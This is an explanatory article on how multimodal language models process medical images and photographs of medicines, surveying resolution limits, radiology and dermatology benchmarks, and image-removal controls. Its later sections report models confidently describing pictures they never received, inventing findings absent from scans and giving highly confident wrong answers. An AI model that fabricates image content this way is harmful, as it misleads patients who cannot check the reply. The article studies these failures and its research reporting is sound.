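# How reliably multimodal language models read medical images and photographs of medicines, and why their answers are harder to check than answers about text

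## How a language model reads a picture, and the steps its answer depends on

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, so anyone with a phone can photograph a rash, a loose tablet or an X-ray film, ask about it and get a fluent reply, without needing a hospital's permission. Few of the uses that developers are trying out in radiology, pathology and general medicine have reached routine care, however, according to the review *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

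The person who uploads a picture often cannot read it, which is usually why they ask. They have to notice any error from the words of the reply alone. Whether they can depends on the steps the model took to get from the picture to the reply.

### From pixels to sentences

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. A language model processes tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A picture must also be converted into tokens before the model can use it. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) describes a chain that runs from preprocessing through patches, a vision encoder and a projection to the language model. If one stage loses a detail, the later stages can't recover it from the picture.

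Preprocessing is mostly resizing. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model still used in research, pads every picture to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). InternVL3.5, a newer open model, can split a large picture into tiles and process each separately. Most commercial services now keep the picture's proportions and shrink it only if it exceeds a size limit. The software then cuts the result into patches, which in most current designs are squares 14 to 32 pixels on a side.

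The vision encoder is the part of the model that turns these patches into lists of numbers the language model can process. It is itself a neural network, often with several hundred million parameters. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 14-pixel patches, which form a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. It then averages each block of 16 neighbouring patches into one, which leaves 256 units called image tokens. Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, and these tokens are all that the language model receives of the picture.

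Developers usually train the encoder beforehand on a separate task. One common method uses captioned pictures and teaches the network to give each picture and its caption similar numerical representations. This rewards the network for keeping details that help tell captions apart, and may reward it less for keeping details such as the third character on a tablet. Some recent models have no encoder. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without one on the same data and with the same total computing power. The models without an encoder did worse on questions about pictures, even when the researchers gave them an equal number of extra parameters elsewhere, and the gap was widest for reading text and charts. Reserving part of the network for vision mattered more than training the encoder beforehand, which made little difference.

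Next comes a connecting layer, also called a connector or projector, which converts the encoder's output into the format of the language model's own tokens. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole model as one expression:

VLM(x, σ) = LM( FLAT( CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ) ) )

Here x is the image and σ is the question. The encoder ψ turns the image into numbers, CONN is the connecting layer, and φ turns the question into numbers. FLAT joins the two sets of tokens into a single sequence, from which the language model, LM, predicts the answer one token at a time.

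Li and colleagues also tried to measure what the connecting layer loses. For each image, they listed the most similar other images according to the encoder's output, then made a second list using the connecting layer's output. In two open models, LLaVA and Idefics2, only about half of the neighbours stayed the same. In a third, Qwen2.5-VL, roughly a tenth did, yet that model became better at finding pictures of the same bird species after the connecting layer, so a changed list does not always mean that useful information was lost. In a second test, which is easier to interpret, the researchers trained another network to reconstruct the encoder's output from the connecting layer's output, patch by patch, and looked at where it failed. When asked for the fifth number in one photograph, LLaVA wrongly answered "18". The reconstruction network could not recover several of the patches that held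 the right answer.

The language model's final step matters most for anyone trying to check its answer. *Hawkeye* (2026), which describes a model for reading illegible text, gives the standard rule that the output is the text y that maximises P(y | I, p), the probability of y given the image I and the prompt p. The answer depends on the picture, the wording of the question and what the model learned from text in training. The output includes no separate report of what the picture contained. When the image tokens carry little information about a detail, the rule still produces a most likely sentence, and the question and the training text mostly determine which one. Schild and de Melo studied one small open model, Qwen2-VL-2B, which is now old and has two billion parameters. They found that text dominated its early and middle layers, and that differences in the placement of the picture showed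 up only in the later ones. The balance may well be different in larger models.

### What happens to a one-millimetre character

The loss of detail from resizing is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a photograph of a few tablets is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 200 mm of tabletop, which gives 20 pixels per millimetre. The imprint is the letters and numbers stamped or printed on a tablet or capsule to identify the product. If a character in the imprint is 1 mm wide, it is 20 pixels wide in the photograph. If the service shrinks the photograph to a width of 1,000 pixels, the character is only 5 pixels wide, and a 3 and an 8 begin to look much alike.

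How closely this matches practice depends on the model. Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, limits images for Claude 4.7 and later models to 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens, each covering a patch of 28 by 28 pixels. For older Claude models, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. Gemini 3 and 4 models use 1,120 tokens per image by default, with settings from 280 to 2,240, according to Google's *Media resolution*. OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels, according to its developer documentation. GPT-6 Astra keeps an ordinary photograph at full size by default and rejects one that needs more than 30,000 patches. Older OpenAI models first fit the picture into a square 2,048 pixels on each side, then reduce its shorter side to 768 pixels. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the full resizing procedure for an open model, in which each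 token covers 48 by 48 pixels.

These rules give the following widths for the photograph of the tablets. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) estimated the Gemini figure from tests because Google does not publish how many pixels a token covers. They also measured the sizes for GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI's guide does not list.

| Model and setting | Width of photograph received (pixels) | Width of a 1 mm character (pixels) |
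|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4,000 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | about 2,300 | about 11.5 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" setting | 1,824 | 9 |
| Gemma 4, 1,120 tokens | 1,824 | 9 |
| Older Claude models | about 1,270 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 | 1,024 | 5 |
| Gemma 4, 280 tokens | 912 | 4.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 | 1.7 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 therefore receive the 5-pixel character, while several newer models receive two to four times as much detail. An older model's poor result on small print may be partly due to the resizing, so it can't be assumed to apply to a newer model without a new test.

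Vohra and Xu tested how large letters must be for seven models to read them. They used random five-character codes in black on a white label, at ten sizes and on plain grey backgrounds of four sizes. On the smallest background, 1,024 pixels wide, the smallest letters that each model could read half the time were 6 pixels high or less. On a background 4,096 pixels wide, about the width of the tablet photograph, they were 6.5 pixels high for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 7.5 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5, measured before any shrinking. A 20-pixel character is well above all of these heights, but if it were shrunk to 5 pixels, it would be near the limit even for the models of November 2026.

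The codes were a best case, though, because an imprint is often pressed into the tablet in the same colour as the rest of it, and glare or a worn edge can hide half a letter. Vohra and Xu tested no medical pictures, but they asked 601 questions about small objects in large everyday, aerial and surveillance photographs, and a readable size was not enough for these. In the one set that marked where each object was, the typical object measured 36 pixels across its shorter side, yet cutting the photograph into tiles still raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 8 to 18 percentage points. Over all 601 questions, these models gained 11.1 to 14.5 points. Part of the gain came from undoing the shrinking, and the researchers believe part came from the object filling more of each picture.

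A user can get some of this benefit by moving the camera closer. If a photograph with the same pixel width covers 50 mm instead of 200 mm, a 1 mm character starts at 80 pixels wide and is still 20 pixels wide after the image is shrunk to 1,000 pixels wide.

Nothing prompts the user to do so, however. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude's service shrinks an oversized picture without notice unless a developer asks for an error message instead. The model's reply may or may not hint that detail was lost. Vohra and Xu examined questions that a model got right from tiles but wrong from the whole photograph, most likely because the detail had been lost on the way to the model. Claude and Gemini models both replied that they could not tell in about half of these cases. But the Gemini models gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 70 or more out of 100 in 43%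 to 48% of the cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the Claude models.

### Other places where detail goes missing

Like resizing, dividing a picture into patches can cause errors, because a patch boundary can run through the middle of a character, so that neither patch holds all of it. Schild and de Melo pasted pictures onto larger white canvases without changing the original pixels, then repeated the questions. Accuracy fell by up to 10% when they added white space in both directions, and by 5% to 18% when they added it in one direction only, which makes a long thin picture. The thin pictures produced fewer tokens but reduced accuracy more, so their unusual shape seems to have been a greater problem than the useless tokens added by the blank area. Most of the models tested were older open ones. The result suggests that the amount of bare table around tablets in a photograph can change a model's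 answer.

Lesions in a mammogram are few and often cover less than 5% of the picture, and shrinking the picture easily destroys them, according to *Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography Vision-Language Model with Differentiable Subset Sampling* (2026). The system it proposes scans a small version of the mammogram first, then picks out a few patches to examine at full size. In *The Impact of Image Resolution on Biomedical Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2-VL 2B, on full-size biomedical pictures and tested it on shrunken ones. Its accuracy fell from 97.2% to 48.5% at classifying cells under the microscope, from 98.5% to 80.8% on cervical smears, and only from 42.5% to 38.5% on a set of radiology questions. A model trained on shrunken pictures also did worse when given full-size ones, so some of the loss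 comes from the mismatch between training and test sizes rather than from missing detail.

Google DeepMind's figures for Gemma 4 show a similarly small change to the one on the radiology questions. Cutting the number of image tokens from 1,120 to 280 lowered the largest version's score on questions about infographics from 92.0% to 82.8%. The same cut lowered its score only from 61.3% to 60.7% on the picture questions of MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to score models). The medical pictures in that test may need little fine detail, or the written part of each question may provide much of the answer. The scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. If the second is correct, they are a poor guide to how well the model reads pictures.

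OpenAI warns that its models are unsuitable for specialised medical images such as CT scans and tells people not to use them for medical advice. Anthropic says that Claude is not designed to interpret complex diagnostic scans such as CTs or MRIs, and warns that it may make mistakes with low-quality, rotated or very small pictures. Neither company's models read the metadata in an image file. Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM, which can record the scale and how the patient was positioned, but the ordinary picture file a patient uploads lacks this information.

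### How a classifier differs

Much of the medical image software that came before chatbots does one job. A conventional mammography system scores how suspicious a mammogram looks and may mark the suspicious area, but it cannot answer questions about other images, such as a photograph of a rash. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues note that the AI pathology products with regulatory approval tend to cover a single group of diseases or a single type of tissue.

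*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs on the same chest X-rays. It tests five open vision-language models and a simple classifier, which uses a fixed image encoder and a separate statistical formula for each finding. On questions about whether a finding was present, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 68.5%, higher than any of the vision-language models. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of present findings a system detects and the share of absent ones it correctly rules out, so guessing scores 50%.) But the classifier could answer only that kind of question, so it could not answer another 696 questions in the test, which asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray.

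Narrow software can also fail. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat, the classifier answered yes to 84% of the questions. In a clinic, the staff would notice the cat. They know what kind of image the system expects and what its score refers to, and a regulator can ask for its error rate on that one task. A vision-language model accepts any picture with any question, so no single error rate describes it. At home, the only person supervising it may be the one who needed help with the picture.

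### Four steps behind every answer

A classifier's score usually goes to a professional, who decides what to do about it. A chatbot often gives advice itself, and that advice is sound only if four things go right. The image has to reach the model. The model has to see the image's features correctly, such as the colour, shape and imprint of a tablet or the shadow on an X-ray. It has to identify the right drug or diagnosis from those features. And the medical advice has to follow from that drug or diagnosis.

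Suppose a user photographs a white tablet stamped "M 3" (an invented example) and asks whether it is safe to take two. If the upload fails, the model should say so, but it may instead produce a mirage, a confident description of an image it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) showed that leading models of late 2025 did this. If the picture arrives but the model misreads the stamp as "M 8", it may correctly name the product with that stamp and give excellent advice about it. Every sentence in the reply could then be true of a different tablet from the user's. The model might also read "M 3" correctly but match it to the wrong drug, or name the right drug but get the dose wrong.

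If the same user had typed "my tablet is stamped M 3", they would have done the first two steps themselves, and they could check their description against the tablet and correct it. The drug's name and the advice about it could still be wrong, but both are stated in words, so the user could check them with a leaflet or a pharmacist. When the user sends a photograph, the model also produces the description, and a reply that goes straight to the advice doesn't show it.

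Asking the model to state what it read helps with a tablet, since most people can compare the characters it reports with those on the tablet. It helps much less with an X-ray. If the model reports a faint shadow at the base of the left lung, a patient who cannot find that area on the image cannot check whether the shadow is there.

A model can also answer correctly when a step has failed. If the question mentions fever and a cough, "pneumonia" is a fair guess whatever the X-ray shows. Researchers therefore separate accuracy from image use, which is whether the answer depends on what the picture shows rather than what the question suggests. Opinions differ on how much of the models' success depends on the image. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues credit vision-language models with the ability to associate and reason, beyond matching familiar patterns. Lotfinia and colleagues found one medical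 model that said yes to every question it answered, whichever X-ray it received, and four systems, including the classifier, whose answers did change with the picture. A general verdict on the technology would therefore be wrong about at least some of these systems.

Most of the published evidence covers only part of this chain. Comparisons with specialists score the final diagnosis, so they don't show which step caused a wrong answer or whether a right answer depended on the picture. Researchers test whether the picture mattered with a text-only control, in which the model gets the question without the image, or an image swap, which keeps the question and changes the picture. Blurring the picture tests how well the model detects its features, while rewording the question tests how much the wording affects the name the model gives. Pills and medicine packaging carry the correct reading on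 them, so a study can distinguish a misread imprint from a wrong drug name, which a database lookup might prevent. Studies of confidence test whether the model signals that any step may have failed. They measure calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right, and abstention, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a human when unsure. Only studies that observe patients can test the last step, in which somebody follows or ignores the advice.

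## Comparisons with specialists, and with text questions in the same exams

The most direct test of a vision-language model is to give it the same images as a group of doctors and mark both sets of answers. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) did this with 50 cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Radiologists and trainees from several institutions submitted candidate cases, and two experienced radiologists picked the final set for its difficulty. Each case was a single image (24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays) with one definite diagnosis that a good reader could reach from the image alone. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five models each named one diagnosis per case, without patient history. An exact answer earned a full point and a partly correct one earned half.

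The radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%. The models, which the researchers used through their public websites in August 2025, scored lower than both groups. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 just 1%. In a separate run through GPT-5's programming interface, making it reason for longer raised the average reply time from about 10 seconds to 66, but accuracy only from 25% to 26%.

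The researchers also read the models' reasoning to see where it went wrong. In one case GPT-5 missed a ballooning at the lower end of a ureter, described cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. In another it correctly saw that a collarbone was raised, but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder joint when the injury was at the outer end of the collarbone. Polycystic kidney disease is a sensible diagnosis for somebody with cysts in both kidneys, so a reader can find the error only by looking at the image, as with a misread tablet stamp.

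The ranking lasted about two months. On 20 November 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that the new Google model scored 51% on the same 50 cases through a web interface. It averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface.

Gemini 3 Pro may not have passed the trainees, despite the paper's title. The original paper breaks the scores down by type of scan, and the trainees got 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which can't average to the reported 45%. Weighted by the number of cases, these scores come to about 56%, which would put the trainees between Gemini 3 Pro's two scores. The radiologists were at least 26 points ahead either way, although on a later set of 200 cases Gemini 3 Pro's raw accuracy came close to the experts', according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading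 X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

The gap between models and specialists varies with the questions used. *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) used 106 multiple-choice questions with images from Radiopaedia, a public website of radiology cases. Expert neuroradiologists averaged 91.5%, Gemini 2.5 about 70% and GPT-5 about 68%. Both models did better than GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, and in some comparisons matched or beat radiology residents. However, models can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly, and they may have seen cases from a public website during training.

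OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on quiz questions from the Radiological Society of North America, which Datta and colleagues cite as statistically no different from the radiologists' result. The comparison group was only two senior radiologists, and the test was 95 questions from the society's 2024 meeting, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*. Within about a year, researchers could truthfully report both that a leading model equalled radiologists and that all leading models were well below trainees. Either finding is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used.

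### Who chooses the picture

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of images called slices, often hundreds of them, and a disease may be visible on only a few. In RadLE, someone who knew the diagnosis had already reduced each case to one image. A study from University Hospital RWTH Aachen, *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), gave its models the same help. Two radiologists went through 180 X-ray, CT and MRI examinations and chose the image that showed the disease most clearly in each. The researchers then tested seven models against confirmed diagnoses between December 2024 and March 2025. No doctors took the test for comparison.

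Accuracy ranged from 8.1% for LLaVA to 29.2% for Gemini 2.0. Adding the patient's age, sex and main complaint raised the average across all seven systems from 10.6% to 24.0%. Doctors use this information too, but the models' explanations often attributed the answer to symptoms or age without mentioning any specific feature of the image. Some of the gain may therefore have come from guessing a likely disease for that kind of patient.

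The Aachen radiologists also checked what the models claimed to see. About 74% of the replies described at least one finding that was absent from the image, and even Gemini 2.0, the best system, invented findings or mistook the type of scan or body part in about half of its replies. Yet the findings Gemini 2.0 described, whether or not they were in the image, fit its stated diagnosis in 96% of cases. A patient can judge whether an explanation fits together, but doing so would rarely reveal these errors.

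A reply that correctly identifies a picture as a brain MRI seen from above gives a lay reader little reason to trust the diagnosis that follows. Fewer than 5% of replies named the wrong type of scan or body part. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on single brain images. The models nearly always recognised the type of scan and the plane of the slice, but they had far more trouble naming the exact disease, and more trouble with multiple sclerosis and rare abnormalities than with tumours.

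Patients who download their own scan have to decide which slices to send, a problem that these tests remove. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), known as RadM-Bench, measured how much that choice matters. It contains 720 cases, half from a European teaching collection and half from routine work at a Chinese hospital. Ten models listed five possible diagnoses for each case. Two radiologists, who didn't know which model had written which list, graded the diagnoses from 0 to 3. A diagnosis earned one point for naming the general class of disease and three for also giving its location and cause, but it earned less if it was lower on the list.

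For the Chinese cases, the researchers gave the models the written patient history alone, then the history with a few slices that a radiologist had selected, then the history with the whole scan as a video. The average scores of four commercial models were as follows.

| Input | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
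| History and selected slices | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| History and one frame in five | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| History and every frame | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The slices selected by a radiologist helped all ten models. The complete scan contained much more information, but all eight models that could process every frame did worse with it than with the selection. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the complete scan did not improve on its results from the written history alone. These models probably couldn't find the few important frames in a typical scan of 163. By choosing the slices, the radiologist had done part of the diagnosis for them. A patient who picks a slice at random gives the model neither the complete scan nor an expert selection.

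Scores also depended on the source of the cases. With selected images, o3 scored 1.14 on the public teaching cases and 0.79 on the private hospital ones. It may have seen some of the teaching cases in training, or the hospital cases may have been less clear-cut. The Chinese model InternVL3-78B scored higher on the hospital cases (0.75) than on the teaching cases (0.48), so no single explanation fits every model.

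A model can learn to handle complete scans better than this. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, trained a specialised model, Neuro-VL, on nearly a million brain CT and MRI examinations from the University of Michigan's hospitals. They asked it almost 32,000 questions about complete examinations, many of them from public collections in other countries. Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 in 16 of 17 groups of questions and scored an average of 15.9 percentage points higher across all 17. The team built both the model and the test, which may favour Neuro-VL somewhat. No radiologist answered the questions for comparison, since many of the reference answers came from radiologists' reports. Still, the lead on outside collections suggests that GPT-5.4 lacked training on such scans, which hospitals mostly keep private.

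### Skin photographs

Patients can photograph their own skin. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and four open models on 5,811 cases that hospital doctors had referred to dermatologists between 2014 and 2023. The doctors took most of the photographs with ordinary cameras or phones, with varying light and framing, so the images probably resemble a patient's own more than textbook pictures do. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the model's first three suggestions.

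GPT-4.1 was right in 24.65% of cases when given only the photographs, and the best open model, MedGemma-4B, was right in 13.35%. On three public collections, GPT-4.1 had scored between 32% and 49%. The quality of the photographs may explain part of the drop, but more of the hospital patients' cases were also severe (44%, compared with under 20% in the public collections).

When the researchers added the referring doctor's note, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 38.93%. It was 47% when the note suggested a diagnosis and 32% when it didn't. Adding a note without a suggested diagnosis also made GPT-4.1 wrong on about a third of the cases it had got right from the photographs alone. A patient who describes a rash along with the picture may therefore help or mislead the model without being able to tell which.

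For a patient, learning whether to see a doctor soon is arguably more important than learning the name of the disease. From photographs alone, GPT-4.1 recognised only 36% of the severe cases as severe. With the notes, it recognised between 55% and 65%.

Dermatologists also scored the explanations from some of the open models. Most were factually sound, even when the diagnosis was wrong, but explanations for wrong diagnoses were much less specific about what the skin looked like. For MedGemma-4B on hospital cases, the average specificity score was above 4 when the diagnosis was right and just over 1 when it was wrong. A lay reader might notice that a reply never mentions the shape, border or texture of the rash, but this is a weak warning sign because dermatologists gave the scores and the models were small.

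The study has no human score to compare with these figures. It treats the dermatologists' diagnoses as correct, and the dermatologists had the notes as well as the photographs. It therefore doesn't show how often a dermatologist would be right from the photograph alone, though chatbot users often ask the model to do this. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so a current model may do considerably better.

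### Text and picture questions from one exam

Specialist exams have more questions and provide human candidates' results for comparison. The first vision-language models did badly on them. GPT-4o correctly answered 59% of 222 image questions from national radiology boards and GPT-4V 54%, and neither passed, according to Radiology Business' *Popular LLMs confidently fail at answering image-based board questions*. By 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 76.0% and o3 75.0% on another board exam with many images, cited in the Aachen paper, on which the average human candidate scored 72.9%.

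Passing an exam full of images does not prove that a model can read them. Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, tested eight models on 233 questions from Japan's radiology board exam, each with at least one image. In April and May 2025 they gave each model the questions twice, with the images and without. The top scorer, o3, got 72% with the images and 67% without them. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored about 20% at most. The rest of the 67% came from applying medical knowledge to the wording and the options.

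Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more from the images, rising from 59% to 70%. GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest model tested, scored 42% with them and 44% without. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 showed a statistically significant gain. Two radiologists also rated the explanations without knowing which model had written them, and both tended to prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro's to o3's. So o3 may have been worse at reading images, despite its higher exam score. The images averaged only about 480 pixels across, so the services probably didn't shrink them enough for that to be the main obstacle.

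Researchers can also split an exam into questions with and without images. Young, Paloka and colleagues, in *Performance Comparison of Cutting-Edge Large Language Models on the ACR In-Training Examination*, tested models on 106 questions from the American College of Radiology's (ACR) test for trainees. OpenAI's o1 did best overall with 71.7%, followed by GPT-4o with 69.8%. GPT-4o scored significantly higher on the text questions than on the image questions.

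Two results for GPT-4 give a rough idea of the size of such a gap. It scored 59.4% on the mixed set of text and image questions. In a different team's study, GPT-4 Turbo scored 78% on 50 text-only questions from the 2022 in-training test, according to AuntMinnie's *Can an open-source large language model make the grade in radiology?*. The difference is about 19 points, but the questions and the versions of GPT-4 were different, so the true gap could easily be much larger or smaller.

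Even an exact gap between scores on text and image questions wouldn't measure vision alone, because the two kinds of question can also test different medical knowledge. A text question might ask which scan is unsafe for a patient with a certain implant, a fact that appears in many books. An image question might require the candidate to recognise a rare tumour and then choose its treatment. A model could recognise the tumour and still choose the wrong treatment. Conversely, an image question whose wording gives the answer away makes the model's vision look better than it is.

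Scores from human trainees would help to separate the two effects. Suppose a model gets 80% of the text questions and 50% of the image questions, while trainees get 75% and 60% (invented figures). The model's gap is 30 points, but the trainees have a gap of 15, which suggests that the image questions are simply harder. The remaining estimate is

(80 − 50) − (75 − 60) = 15 points.

This is still imperfect, because what is hard for a trainee may be easy for a model trained on medical textbooks. But it would be a fairer estimate of the model's particular weakness with images than the raw 30 points.

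A model may also have memorized the answers to published exams. Young and colleagues rewrote 63 of the image questions but kept the original images. Accuracy was 49.2% on the new versions and 56.1% on the matching originals. The difference was not statistically significant, which suggests that memorization was not the main source of the scores, though a test with so few questions could have missed a modest effect.

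### Results for newer models

In a study published in *ClinEdge* in October 2026, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan tested seven consumer services, using models released that year at their highest reasoning settings. Doctors chose 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic X-rays, because each had a feature that they expected to defeat a model. An orthopaedic surgeon and a panel of 19 other doctors judged the replies, and an open answer passed only if it amounted to acceptable care for that patient. Microsoft Copilot and the open model Sarvam 105B did best, passing 8 of the 32 cases each. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each passed 7, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed 5. The differences between systems were too small to support a ranking. On one hip X-ray, all seven systems missed the same second fracture.

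A pass rate of about one in five is a poor estimate of how often these models are wrong in ordinary use. The doctors chose cases to be hard for the models, and no human readers took the test, so a surgical trainee's score is unknown. Many failures also concerned the choice of operation or implant, which a patient would not ask a chatbot to decide. One author works for FutrBridge, a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the 28 unpublished cases. The result does show that recent models can still miss a fracture on a single X-ray, even without a large stack of scan slices to search.

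ClinEdge also suggests that exam scores may not carry over to patients' questions, which are always open-ended. Six of its scenarios appeared both as a multiple-choice question and as an open one, with the same patient and images. In 16 of 42 comparisons, a system passed one version and failed the other. Six of these passes were on the multiple-choice version and ten were on the open one, so neither format was clearly easier.

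None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so we can't tell from them how far those models are from a radiologist. Results from the models that were tested already make some older conclusions out of date. Earlier general models all scored far below trainees on hard cases, but Gemini 3 Pro did not, and the 2025 board exam results no longer support the claim that models fail such tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the Japanese questions with the images than without them, whereas earlier reports found that pictures added nothing. Models may also have less difficulty with complete scans than they did in RadM-Bench, which tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, but the comparison with Neuro-VL suggests that GPT-5.4 still had some.

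### What a diagnostic score leaves out

Most of these tests use patients who are known to have a disease, while many people who upload a scan will have nothing serious. A set like RadLE, in which every case has a diagnosis, can't show how often a model raises a false alarm, but Zhao and colleagues included 320 brain examinations that radiologists had reported as normal. When asked a neutral question, GPT-5.4 reported a significant abnormality in about 12% of them, and Neuro-VL in about 4%. If 95 of every 100 people who uploaded a brain scan were healthy (an invented figure), GPT-5.4 would raise about 11 false alarms and find at most five real abnormalities. A person it flagged would therefore probably be healthy, however well the model scored on difficult cases.

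Radiologists also look at a patient's earlier scans, because an old scar and a new tumour can look alike on a single image. RadLE and the Aachen study included no earlier images. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pairs of examinations from the same patient, it correctly answered 82% of questions about what had changed, compared with 88% for a version of Neuro-VL trained on such pairs. That is fairly good for a general model, but patients benefit only if they have the earlier scan and think to send it.

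The radiologists in RadLE scored 83%, but they worked from single images without a patient history, which is not how they work in a hospital. Their score may therefore understate how accurate they would be in a proper consultation.

Most of these scores also don't show whether the model used the picture. The Japanese study repeated its image questions without the image, but RadLE, the neuroradiology comparison and ClinEdge did not. Lotfinia and colleagues did run such a check for chest X-rays, using text-only models alongside multimodal ones.

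## Experiments that remove or swap the image

In spring 2023, Poland's specialist exam in emergency medicine showed candidates a head CT scan of an injured patient and asked which of five statements about the injury was false. Four describe bleeding between the skull and the tough membrane beneath it. The fifth describes bleeding from veins on the inner side of that membrane, which is a different condition. Anyone who knows both conditions can identify the false statement without looking at the scan.

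Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, give this question as an example from their benchmark. A model that answers correctly may have recognised the bleeding on the scan or may only have compared the statements, and its score is the same in both cases. The wording of shorter questions can also reveal the answer. For example, "What action is the bipolar performing?" names an instrument that surgeons use to seal blood vessels. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SurgCheck*, found that small models lost little accuracy on questions about surgical actions when they received no picture.

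Besides text-only controls and ordinary image swaps, researchers can give the model a plain grey picture, or scramble the original so that it keeps its textures but loses its layout. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) also describes a harder swap, to a similar picture with a different correct answer, in which the model has to detect the detail that changes the answer. Few studies use any of these checks. *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 peer-reviewed studies of how trustworthy medical models are, and only five had tested whether the answers relied on the image.

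### Answers about pictures that never arrived

Asadi and colleagues coined the term "mirage" in a study published in March 2026. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, birds and licence plates. They sent the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 without the pictures and without saying that anything was missing. GPT-5 also judged the replies, and a reply counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any uncertainty.

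On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. With no image to read, GPT-5 wrote a normal report on a chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro found a large stroke in the left half of a brain. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each in textbook detail. A person who saw only one of these replies would miss the contradiction and have no reason to doubt the answer. "They could make very rare, very specific things up," Mohammad Asadi, the first author, said in Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*.

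The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose patients from five kinds of medical image without supplying the images: a brain MRI, a chest X-ray, a heart tracing (ECG), a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and refusals to diagnose were among the most common responses, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered both. These included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment. A failed upload could therefore lead to a false diagnosis that frightens a healthy person.

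The prompts in this second experiment said the message had one attachment and asked for a final diagnosis, which probably encouraged the model to give one. Small changes in wording also had large effects in the first experiment. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' own apps detected missing pictures more often than the programming interfaces did, but stating the number of attachments largely removed this difference.

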